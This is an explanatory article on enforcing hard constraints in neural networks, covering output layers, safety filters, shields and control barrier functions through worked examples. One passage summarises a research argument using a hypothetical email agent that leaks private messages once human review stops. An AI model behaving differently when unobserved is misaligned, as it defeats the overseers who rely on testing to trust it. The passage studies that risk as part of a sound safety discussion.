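# Hard Constraints in Neural Networks and Compliance with Norms

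## What hard constraints are and what they are meant to guarantee

A hard constraint on a neural network makes certain outputs impossible, whatever the network has learned. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets gradually. Training makes some outputs more likely than others, but by itself it does not make any output impossible. To exclude an output, engineers can give the network a last layer that can only produce permitted outputs, or add a separate component that corrects the network's output.

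Many restrictions that people care about are norms, which state what an agent must, may or must not do. A norm can be legal (stop at a red light), ethical (do not deceive) or operational (keep the robot arm inside the marked area). A hard constraint is meant to guarantee compliance with a norm by making the forbidden action impossible, a guarantee that good behaviour in testing cannot provide. Whether it actually guarantees compliance depends on much besides the constraint itself.

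A 2025 recall of Waymo's robotaxi software shows why people want that certainty. That autumn, some robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights had gone off. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software also had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August update changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software sometimes inferred that the car was impeding the bus and moved the car to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The remedy changed the software's priorities so that getting out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped.

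In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations had happened after the company reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has yet to determine what caused the later incidents, so they are weak evidence for any particular conclusion. The original fault is clearer. The duty to stay stopped was one consideration among several, and another outweighed it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that safety is a requirement in safety-critical systems, and that designers should not trade it against speed or comfort.

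### A car and a red light

The definitions use a simpler car, which is 25 m from a stop line and travelling at 10 m/s. Once a second it chooses an acceleration between −4 m/s² (hard braking) and +2 m/s², and holds it for that second. It must not cross the line while the signal is red.

The state, s, is the information that matters for what happens next, which here is the distance to the line, the speed and the colour of the signal. The action, a, is the acceleration. The policy, π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and from here on the policy is a neural network. Some policies output a single action. Others output a probability for each action, π(a|s), and the system draws one at random with those probabilities.

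Reinforcement learning trains such a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to try actions to find out what they lead to, and Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some of those trials will be harmful.

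### Soft and hard constraints

Subtracting reward when the car crosses a red light is a soft constraint, a penalty in training that discourages an output without excluding it. Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second of travel and 20 points for crossing on red. If the policy can predict that the light will stay red for another 30 seconds, then (ignoring the discount) the car loses 30 points by waiting and 20 by crossing, so the policy that maximises reward crosses on red.

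A penalty of 1,000 would remove this particular trade-off, but the car's behaviour would still depend on what the network had learned. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the designer may leave a detail out of the reward, and the agent may then exploit the gap. They add that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy, since trained agents can behave badly in states unlike those they met in training. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) argue in *HardNet++* that, for neural networks generally, penalising violations during training does not ensure that the network respects the constraint in use.

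In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) make a more ambitious argument, mainly about AI agents built on language models. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches a norm only by scoring behaviour, so the agent learns the norm as a penalty on certain conduct and complies as long as complying is the most rewarding option. Their example is an email agent under a norm never to disclose private messages. One version of the agent never forwards any. Another forwards none while somebody reviews its traffic, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. If both behave identically whenever training scores them, they receive the same scores and updates, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

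Baum and colleagues claim that good behaviour under scoring cannot certify good behaviour elsewhere, which seems right for evidence drawn from behaviour alone. They also doubt that looking inside the network could provide evidence strong enough for a certificate. They take no side on which of the two agents training tends to produce, and their argument does not show that trained agents will cheat when nobody is looking. They propose making violations "unavailable rather than unchosen", at least for prohibitions that someone can spell out in advance. They concede that other norms, such as those against misleading framing, need case-by-case interpretation and do not suit this approach.

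A hard constraint makes violations impossible. For each state s, the constraint allows a set of admissible actions A(s), and the executed action must lie in A(s) for every state and every setting of the weights. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) gives the same definition for networks in general, requiring the output f(x) to lie in an allowed set C(x) for each input x. Much of the literature calls admissible actions "safe", but "admissible" also covers norms that have little to do with safety.

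A probabilistic guarantee falls between a soft and a hard constraint. It means that the system will avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft. There may be no action that brings its collision risk to zero, so the designer instead blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Hsu and colleagues accept such a guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner but are much warier of it for cars, because any δ above zero permits some catastrophic failures even when every modelling assumption is true.

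The term "hard constraint" is also used in a different sense. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, applies it to a few bright-line rules against high-stakes behaviour in which Claude should never engage. Anthropic uses these written rules in training, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals. The rules may work very well, but they act through what the model has learned, so they are not hard constraints in the sense used here.

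### Layers and filters

A constraint layer is a final network layer that maps any raw output into the admissible set. It is part of the function that training adjusts. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a layer with its own trainable parts and optimises it together with the rest of the network. The paper contrasts this with enforcing the constraint only after training, which may give worse solutions.

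A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the network proposes before the system executes it, and replaces the action if it is not admissible. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a typical filter has three parts: a monitor that measures how much margin the state and the proposed action leave, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that controls when and how the fallback takes over. In the car, the monitor would compare the distance to the line with the distance needed to stop, and the fallback would be to brake.

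Engineers like filters because they need to verify only the filter and not the much larger network. Learned controllers often come with few formal guarantees, so Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue for adding a provable safety mechanism that works while the system runs. Hsu and colleagues describe an ideal filter that passes every admissible action through unchanged and intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the region where it can stay safe. With such a filter, the designer can train the network purely for the task.

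A shield is a filter that engineers compute from a logical rule and a finite model of the environment. For a drone, the rule might be "never enter a cell that contains a building", and the model might be a grid of cells with the moves between them that the drone and the wind can cause.

Whether a correction is a layer or a filter depends partly on whether it is counted as part of the policy or part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) treats the same correction both ways, and the executed action is admissible in either case. If the correction is part of the policy, training computes how a change in the weights would alter the corrected action. If it is part of the environment, the network's action is corrected before it is executed, and the agent has to learn the effect of the correction from the rewards.

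### Masking, replacement and projection

Designers choose separately how a constraint turns forbidden outputs into allowed ones. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into masking, replacement and projection. With 25 m left to stop and a speed of 10 m/s, the car can accelerate at up to about 0.8 m/s² for the next second and still stop in time, so we can take the admissible set to be −4 to +0.8 m/s².

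Before the system chooses an action, masking sets the probability of every inadmissible action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose the car may pick only whole-number accelerations, and the network gives a probability of 0.5 to +2, 0.1 to +1, 0.3 to 0 and 0.1 to −4. The mask removes +2 and +1 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4. Holding speed (0) now has a probability of 0.75 and hard braking (−4) has 0.25.

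Replacement happens after an action is proposed. If the action is inadmissible, it is replaced with an admissible one that need not resemble it. The substitute can be a random draw from the admissible set or the output of a failsafe controller. If the failsafe is full braking, a proposal of +2 becomes −4, and so does a proposal of +0.9, even though it is only slightly outside the limit.

Projection also acts after an action is proposed, but it replaces that action with the closest one in the admissible set A(s). A proposal of +2 becomes +0.8, while a proposal of −1 is already admissible and stays the same.

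These methods require different things from the engineer. Masking needs a reasonably complete list of admissible actions before the agent chooses, and if the list has only one or two entries, the agent has little to learn from. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but not for many discrete choices. Replacement needs only one action known to be admissible, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a failsafe is the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the whole set of admissible actions. In the literature on shields, masking is called pre-shielding, and correcting an action after the agent proposes it is called post-shielding.

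### The argument for a guarantee

None of this yet connects the constraint to the norm. The claim that a hard constraint guarantees compliance rests on four premises:

1. Every executed action lies in the computed admissible set. For the car, this means that whatever the network outputs, the acceleration that reaches the motor and brakes is one that the constraint has allowed, every second and on time.

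2. The set contains only actions after which the rule can still be kept. It is not enough to exclude accelerations that would carry the car over the line within the next second. At +2 the car covers 11 m in that second and crosses nothing, but it is then 14 m from the line at 12 m/s, and hard braking from that speed takes 18 m. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same trap for a supervisor that passes only legal actions to an agent: the agent may pick one that is legal now and makes a later violation unavoidable. The usual remedy is to keep the agent inside a control-invariant set, a set of states in which some available action always keeps it inside.

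3. The model and observations behind the set are right in deployment. The figure of 18 m assumes brakes that deliver 4 m/s² on the road as it is today, and the calculation also takes for granted that the car has its distance, its speed and the colour of the signal right. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model of the world. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, adds that a filter needs fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error.

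4. The set expresses the norm. The constraint says that the car's position must not pass the line while the signal is red. What the law wants from a driver at a junction is presumably close to that, but it is a different object, and someone had to translate the one into the other.

If all four premises hold and the car starts from a state in which it can still stop, it complies with the norm. Each admissible action leads to a state that offers another admissible action, so the car always has one available. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version by induction. This shows that the car follows the formal rule in the model. Premise 3 extends the result to the actual road, and premise 4 extends it from the formal rule to the norm.

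Hsu and colleagues take a safety guarantee to mean that a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure under stated conditions. Engineers of automated cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which may include the weather, the type of road and the time of day. If the model assumed dry asphalt, the guarantee does not cover a car on ice. Hsu and colleagues use this definition to answer the common complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard.

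The conclusion also applies only to executed actions. A network could propose +2 at every red light, and a working filter would still stop the car every time. Markgraf and colleagues describe the result of training with the correction outside the policy as an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded environment. Another network might have learned to brake for red lights by itself and never trigger the filter. Neither car would run a red light, so to tell the networks apart, someone has to log the proposed actions or switch off the filter and see what the car does.

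## Network layers whose outputs cannot break a constraint

Of the four premises, engineers can come closest to proving the first, that every executed action lies in the computed admissible set. With a constraint layer, they don't have to test the trained network to find out whether its output stays inside the set. How well this works depends mostly on the set's shape. Exact methods exist for a list of allowed actions or a set with a few straight edges. For sets with curved edges, engineers mostly rely on repeated approximation, which produces outputs that are very close to the set but not always in it.

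### Masking a list of actions

A network that chooses from a list usually gives each action a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions that all have a score of 1, and hence a probability of 0.25 each. Suppose the third action is inadmissible. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, and leaves the other scores alone. The softmax then gives 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. (The exponential of −100,000,000 is not quite zero, but it is far too small for the computer to store, so it rounds to zero.)

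The mask also changes what the network learns. Training follows a gradient, which estimates how a small change in each number would affect the expected return. Suppose the agent draws the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without the mask, the gradient for the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the update raises the first action's score and lowers the others. With the mask, it is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third entry is zero because the mask has overwritten that score with a constant, so changing it has no effect. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. But the gradient carries no information about the forbidden action, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

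Masks can make learning much easier. Huang and Ontañón compared them with penalties in a small strategy game where the agent earns reward by gathering resources. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 possible choices of which unit to command were valid. Agents trained with a mask earned an average return of 40. Agents that instead lost reward for invalid choices averaged 0.5 at the best penalty setting. The mask covered only which unit to command and which unit to attack, so the agents could still choose invalid values for other parts of an action.

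Masking fails when no action is admissible. If the mask overwrites all four scores with the same number, the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25. This raises no error, so the designer has to make sure that at least one action is always admissible.

### HardNet's formula for linear constraints

Accelerations and steering angles are continuous, so their possible values can't all be listed. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2025) deals with linear constraints, which limit a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The weights and limits can depend on the input, as the car's maximum acceleration depends on its distance from the stop line.

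Take a network with two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. Constraints of this kind have the form a·y ≤ b, where a holds the weights in the sum (here 1 and 1) and b is the limit (here 2). For a raw output f, the layer returns

f − a · max(0, a·f − b) / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the raw output is (3, 1), the sum is 4, which is 2 over the limit. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, the layer subtracts 1 from each output and returns (2, 0). A raw output of (1, 0.5) is within the limit, and the layer leaves it alone. This is projection, because (2, 0) is the closest admissible point to (3, 1).

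Control engineers already used this formula for single constraints, and HardNet extends it to several. Put the weights into a matrix A with one row per constraint, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits on the sums Ay. The layer returns

f + A⁺[max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix A⁺ is built so that AA⁺ is the identity matrix, and multiplying the whole expression by A therefore shows what happens to each sum. A sum below its lower limit moves up to that limit, a sum above its upper limit moves down to that limit, and a sum within its limits does not change. This is essentially the whole proof that the output is admissible, and it holds for any vector f, regardless of what the network has learned.

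A layer that keeps the old value of every satisfied sum may change the output more than necessary. Suppose the example also has the constraint y₂ ≤ 1.5. The raw output (3, 1) already satisfies this constraint, so the layer holds y₂ at 1 and lowers only y₁, which gives (1, 1). The closest admissible point is still (2, 0). Min and Azizan note that HardNet does not, in general, find the closest point when there is more than one constraint.

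The proof requires that every input have at least one admissible output and that A have full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. For a network with n outputs, A can then have at most n rows, which gives 2n inequalities if each row has both a lower and an upper limit. This rules out some simple sets. The triangle given by y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 needs three rows for two outputs, and the third row is the sum of the other two. In *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025) object that the limit on the number of constraints excludes a wide range of realistic problems. For sets that fail the rank condition, Min and Azizan fall back on a numerical solver.

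The layer cannot enforce the constraints when no output satisfies all of them. If the car is travelling at 12 m/s and is 14 m from the line, it has to brake at about 5.1 m/s² to stop in time, but its brakes deliver only 4. Its acceleration would have to be at least −4 and at most −5.1, which is impossible whatever the network outputs. Given a raw output of +2, HardNet's formula returns −5.1, which the car cannot carry out.

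### Whether the layer costs the network anything

A useless network can easily satisfy a constraint. For example, if the output must stay below 1, a network that always outputs 0 complies. Min and Azizan therefore ask whether their layer rules out any useful behaviour.

Universal approximation theorems show, roughly, that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Min and Azizan prove a constrained version: if a family of networks can approximate a class of functions, the same networks with HardNet attached can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. This holds because the layer can increase the distance between the network's output and a target that satisfies the constraints only by a bounded factor, so an output that is close enough to the target before correction stays close afterward.

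The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be a practical size. In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The curve had to avoid certain regions. An ordinary network's largest violation of these constraints averaged 3.16 over five runs. HardNet never violated them, even outside the training range, and its average squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary network.

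Another experiment steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles and scored each method on effort and distance from the goal, with lower scores being better. HardNet averaged 519 with no violations. A network trained with penalties scored better, at 480, but broke the safety limits. (These limits were stricter than not hitting the obstacles, so its paths may have looked fine.) A conventional method, which took a controller designed without regard to obstacles and corrected it at every step, also had no violations but scored 948. In this test, satisfying the constraint worsened the score much less when the network trained with it than when the correction came afterwards. These are small simulated problems, so I would not expect the exact ratios to hold elsewhere.

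### Projecting by repeated steps

Many sets that are too complicated for HardNet's formula are still convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The triangle above is convex, and so is a disc. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), also written Pinet, projects onto such sets.

One method splits a hard projection into two easy ones. For linear constraints, it adds a coordinate for each weighted sum of the outputs. The equations that tie these new coordinates to the outputs then form a flat surface, and the inequalities become upper and lower limits on single coordinates. Projecting onto either of these sets takes one formula and little compute. It is harder to find the point in both sets that is closest to the raw output. The Douglas-Rachford algorithm does this by alternating between the two sets and using the disagreement between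 them to adjust the next attempt.

With enough rounds, the result gets arbitrarily close to the true projection. In practice the computer stops after a fixed number of rounds, at a point on the flat surface, so any equality constraints hold up to rounding, but the inequalities hold only approximately. Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems with up to 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. They accepted an answer if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of the best known. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of the test problems. DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs with gradient steps, left unacceptably large violations on the bigger problems.

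Training also requires calculating how a change in the raw output would change the projected one. Tracing that effect back through every round would take a lot of memory. Grontas and colleagues instead use the fact that another round changes nothing once the algorithm has converged. For example, the update s ← 0.5s + y settles at a value where s = 0.5s + y. If y increases by d, then s must increase by an amount e with e = 0.5e + d, so e = 2d, however many rounds it took to converge. The general form of this argument is the implicit function theorem, and Πnet applies it by solving one system of linear equations for each output. Since the algorithm stops before it fully converges, the gradient is approximate too.

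### Building the output inside the set

In some layers, the network's raw numbers describe a position within the allowed set, so the output never needs correcting. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents one such layer, called ConstraintNet. For a set with straight edges, the network outputs one score for each corner, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer returns the weighted average of the corners. The triangle has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so equal scores give (0.67, 0.67). No combination of scores can produce a point outside the triangle. The output can get arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it, because softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1. Unlike HardNet, ConstraintNet has no trouble with a triangle. However, the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of outputs,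 unless the outputs have independent limits and the layer can treat them separately.

Another approach starts from a point known to be inside the set. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks with Output Hard Constraints* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2023) describes a layer in which the network chooses a direction from that point and what fraction of the distance to the edge to travel. If the set is convex, every point on that path is in the set.

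*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) develops this idea to solve a problem with ordinary projection. In the triangle, the raw outputs (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 1) all project to the corner (2, 0). A small change to (5, 1) in any direction still gives (2, 0), so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction for improving the network. Reinforcement learning agents trained with a projection can have the same problem.

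Their layer draws a line from an interior point u₀ to the raw output u and finds the point q where the line leaves the set (or takes q = u if u is already inside). It then returns

u₀ + r · (q − u₀)

where r is a number below 1 that grows with the distance between u and u₀. With u₀ at (0.5, 0.5), the line to (3, 1) leaves the triangle at (1.33, 0.67). If r is 0.9 at that distance, the layer returns (1.25, 0.65). A raw output further along the same line has a larger r and so ends up a little closer to the edge. Different raw outputs therefore always give different final outputs, and the gradient is never zero merely because the layer has merged them. It does become very small for raw outputs far outside the set.

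Schneider and Kuhn tested the layer on choosing a portfolio of 11 assets, with no more than 25% in any one. They measured the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. Soft-radial projection achieved 0.70, an existing method that stops at the edge of the set 0.60, and ordinary projection 0.44. The second task was sending ride-sharing cars to city zones. The cars served 72% of demand with ordinary projection and 84% with either soft-radial projection or the method that stops at the edge, which merges raw outputs as ordinary projection does. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary projection performs poorly than that merging is the reason.

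One drawback of the layer is that its outputs never reach the edge of the admissible set, where the best action often lies. For example, a car that needs to gain speed as quickly as possible should use the maximum admissible acceleration. The layer also changes outputs that were already admissible, so engineers cannot simply attach it to a finished network.

Constante Flores and colleagues combine two networks so that no interior point has to be known for each input. A task network is trained to give the best answer, and a safe network gives an admissible one. The final output is (1 − α) times the task output plus α times the safe output, where α is the smallest number between 0 and 1 that satisfies every constraint. If the task output is (3, 1) and the safe output is (0.5, 0.5), then α is 2/3 and the result is (1.33, 0.67), the same point on the edge as before. The method works even when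 there are more constraints than outputs, and they prove a universal approximation theorem for it.

The safe network is a simple linear function that the designers optimise in advance so that its output is admissible for every input in an assumed range. The guarantee covers only that range. For an input outside it, the safe output may itself break the constraint, and then there may be no α that gives an admissible output.

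### Curved edges and separate pieces

A layer that averages corners or draws straight lines can fail when the set of allowed outputs is not convex. For example, a driver can pass a parked lorry on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the lorry. Grontas and colleagues planned routes for fleets of vehicles with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but left collision avoidance for future work. *ShardNet* (2026) combines a classification network with a projection layer to handle sets made of several straight-edged pieces, such as the routes to the left and the routes to the right. The method requires at least one piece to be non-empty for every input.

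Curved constraints are harder to enforce. The usual approach is to replace the curve near the current output with a straight line, move the output to that line, and repeat. Suppose the output must lie on a circle of radius 2 and the network proposes (3, 0). The first step gives (2.167, 0), the second (2.006, 0) and the third (2.00001, 0). The error shrinks very quickly, but the output is never exactly on the circle.

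In *ENFORCE*, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) use this method for equality constraints and add steps until the error falls below a tolerance the user sets. They tested it on a problem with one input, two outputs and a nonlinear equation linking them. The worst error was below 0.0001% of the largest value in the problem, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network and 8% for one trained with penalties. ENFORCE does not yet handle inequalities, and each step requires a lot of computation when there are more than about 1,000 constraints.

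A network trained with a correction applied to its outputs can learn a function far from the right one, as long as the corrected outputs are right. To counter this, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann added a penalty on the size of the correction, which kept the raw outputs closer to the target and roughly halved the number of steps needed at inference.

HardNet++, the method of Goertzen and colleagues, also covers inequalities. HardNet can get stuck when the edges curve because it holds satisfied constraints fixed, so HardNet++ makes each step somewhat smaller than the straight-line approximation suggests. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the constraints are smooth and do not change too steeply, and if the violation always has a clear downhill direction until it reaches zero.

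The last condition fails at the exact centre of the circle. Every direction is equally good there, so the method computes a step of zero and stays at (0, 0), a distance of 2 from the nearest admissible point. A network is unlikely to output the exact centre, but a hard constraint is supposed to hold for every setting of the weights, and some settings produce that output.

The remaining errors are also larger than one might expect from a "hard" constraint. Goertzen and colleagues used HardNet++ to plan ten moves for a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with 500 correction steps per plan. Over 100 starting positions, the worst error in the equations of motion was 0.058, and a quantity that the obstacle constraint required to be at least 1 fell short by up to 0.006. With penalties alone, these figures were 0.209 and 0.045. Engineers who have a reliable bound on an inequality's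 error can tighten the limit by that amount, but an average over test cases does not provide such a bound.

### What the layer guarantees

A layer with an exact formula guarantees that its output f(x) lies in the supplied set C(x) for every input x and every setting of the weights, as long as C(x) is not empty and the formula's other conditions hold. The guarantee applies even to an untrained network with random weights or one trained on a badly designed reward. For these layers, premise 1 is about as secure as the software that implements them, provided nothing alters the action between the layer and the motor.

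Brosowsky and colleagues assume that an external source supplies C(x). This source could be a human expert, a set of rules or a second neural network. The guarantee is the same for each, though the quality of C(x) may differ greatly between them.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) applies HardNet to a policy that chooses one of 8,640 plans for an air strike in a wargame simulator, including plans to stand down. A mission counts as a violation if too few crewed aircraft survive, if an aircraft returns with too little fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. HardNet caps the score of every excluded plan at a large negative number. Each row of A then picks out a single plan, and the matrix formula reduces to masking, which gives excluded plans a probability of zero.

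Bagci and colleagues warn that the policy can still violate a limit. Five learned classifiers, rather than the layer, decide which plans belong in the set by predicting each plan's risk. A plan qualifies only if all five predict a risk of at most 5%, except that standing down always qualifies, so the set is never empty. The predictions can be wrong, and even when they are right, an admissible plan with a 3% risk will sometimes go badly. During training, the policy also deliberately flies some excluded plans, within a strict quota, because the classifiers could not otherwise learn where the danger begins.

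In testing, the plans that the HardNet policy recommended led to violations in 16 of 3,000 missions, compared with 1,325 for a policy trained without constraints. A learner that used an adjustable penalty had 12 violations with its recommended plans. But when the researchers drew plans at random according to each policy's probabilities, the penalty learner had 174 violations in 3,000 missions and the HardNet policy had only 19, because its mask also removes risky plans that are not the policy's top choice.

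For one training run, Bagci and colleagues checked the admitted plans on 400 further missions in one scenario before the final test. Of these missions, 21 ended in a violation, slightly above the permitted 5%. The layer had worked correctly, since every plan flown was in the admitted set, but the classifiers had let too many risky plans into that set. The researchers then lowered the risk threshold from 5% to 1.3%.

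Closed airspace was easier to handle, because a planner can compute before take-off whether the main strike route crosses it. The HardNet policy never entered closed airspace in its 6,000 test missions, while the unconstrained policy entered it in 1,000 of 3,000. But only two of the five scenarios contained closed airspace, and in one of them two of the three trained HardNet policies stood down.

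## Choosing admissible actions so that the rule can still be kept later

Premise 2, that the rule can still be kept after every admissible action, fails if the constraint covers only the next second. For example, if a car is 12 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, such a constraint allows it to accelerate at 2 m/s², because it would travel only 11 m in that second, even though it already needs 12.5 m to stop. A second later, the car is 1 m from the line and moving at 12 m/s, and no acceleration satisfies the constraint.

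Checking two or three steps ahead only postpones the problem. The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s and 7.5 seconds from 30 m/s, so any fixed number of steps is too few at some speed.

### The states from which the car can stop

Braking at 4 m/s², the car takes v/4 seconds to stop from a speed of v. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/8 metres. If the distance to the line is d, the car can stop in time whenever

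v²/8 ≤ d.

The states that satisfy this condition form a control-invariant set, because full braking always keeps the car among them. In one second of full braking, the distance to the line shrinks by v − 2 metres, and so does the stopping distance. (Below 4 m/s, the car simply stops within the second.)

This is also the largest such set, since a car outside it crosses the line even with full braking. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this set to define the ideal filter, which intervenes only when necessary. Engineers often have to settle for a smaller set. Krasowski and colleagues allow for this by letting the check reject some safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

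An acceleration a is admissible if the car is still in the set one second later. A car that starts 25 m from the line at 10 m/s will then be 15 − a/2 metres away and moving at 10 + a, so the condition is

(10 + a)²/8 ≤ 15 − a/2,

which simplifies to a² + 24a − 20 ≤ 0. The largest solution is about 0.81, which is where the earlier limit of +0.8 comes from. If the car accelerates at this limit, a second later it is 14.6 m from the line at 10.8 m/s. That is exactly its stopping distance, so full braking is now the only admissible action. With a network that keeps proposing +2, the passengers will not enjoy the ride.

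The set of admissible actions also depends on how the signal can change. If a green light could turn red without warning, the car would have to approach every green light as though it were red. A three-second amber light removes this need at 10 m/s, because a car within 30 m can reach the line before the light turns red and a car more than 12.5 m away can stop.

The car is an easy case because only two numbers are needed to describe its motion and it has one obvious way to stay safe. For more complicated systems, engineers mostly use one of four methods.

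### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, h can be d − v²/8, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the original condition in the 1940s: a system stays in the set if h is not decreasing whenever it equals zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which applies throughout the set and not only at its edge:

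rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may fall quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, h changes at a rate of −v − va/4. At 25 m and 10 m/s, h is 12.5. If α(h) = h, the condition is −10 − 2.5a ≥ −12.5, so the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If α(h) = h/2, it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. α therefore determines how early the car starts to slow down.

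Some measures of safety do not work as barrier functions. If h were only the distance to the line, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter could not use the condition to choose an acceleration. The designer therefore has to include the speed in h.

The method needs a control-affine model, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then linear in the action, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies it. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, an exact formula gives this action. HardNet uses the same formula for a single constraint.

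Ames and colleagues report a theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller meeting the condition keeps the system in the set indefinitely. Under mild assumptions, such a controller also pulls the system back if noise pushes it out. This recovery does not work for the car, because outside its set the condition requires braking harder than 4 m/s².

The theorem also assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously. The car chooses only once a second, and the condition with α(h) = h allowed an acceleration of 1 m/s², above the largest admissible value of 0.81 m/s². After a second at 1 m/s², the car is 14.5 m from the line, moving at 11 m/s, and needs 15.1 m to stop. Engineers can avoid this by having the controller choose more often or by using a version of the condition for discrete steps.

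Finding h is usually much harder than using it. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed for the search can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control, with the desired speed as a soft constraint and the safe distance as a hard one. For cruise control and lane keeping together, *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) combines physical modelling with sum-of-squares programming. Sum-of-squares programming searches for polynomials that a computer can prove are never negative by writing them as sums of squares.

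### Predictive filters

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the rule throughout and ends in a small region already known to be control-invariant, so it does not have to compute the whole set. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one. If such a plan exists, the filter executes its first action and plans again at the next step. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the known region.

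For the car, the known region could be standing still behind the line. Suppose the filter plans four seconds ahead from 25 m and 10 m/s. A plan that starts with +0.81 and then brakes fully stops the car before the line, but no plan that starts with +2 does. If the filter plans only three seconds ahead, the first action has to be −2 or lower, even if the line is a kilometre away, because otherwise the car will still be moving after three seconds. A short horizon therefore makes the filter too cautious, but not unsafe.

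The filter needs a model, which can be nonlinear, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the model is right and a plan exists at the start, the system keeps the rule indefinitely. The main drawback is that the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every decision. Krasowski and colleagues report that versions that also allow for disturbances are often limited to linear models when the system moves fast. Moving obstacles also cause difficulty, because a region that is safe to stop in now may not be safe later.

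Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution, to steer the system back towards states where the original filter works.
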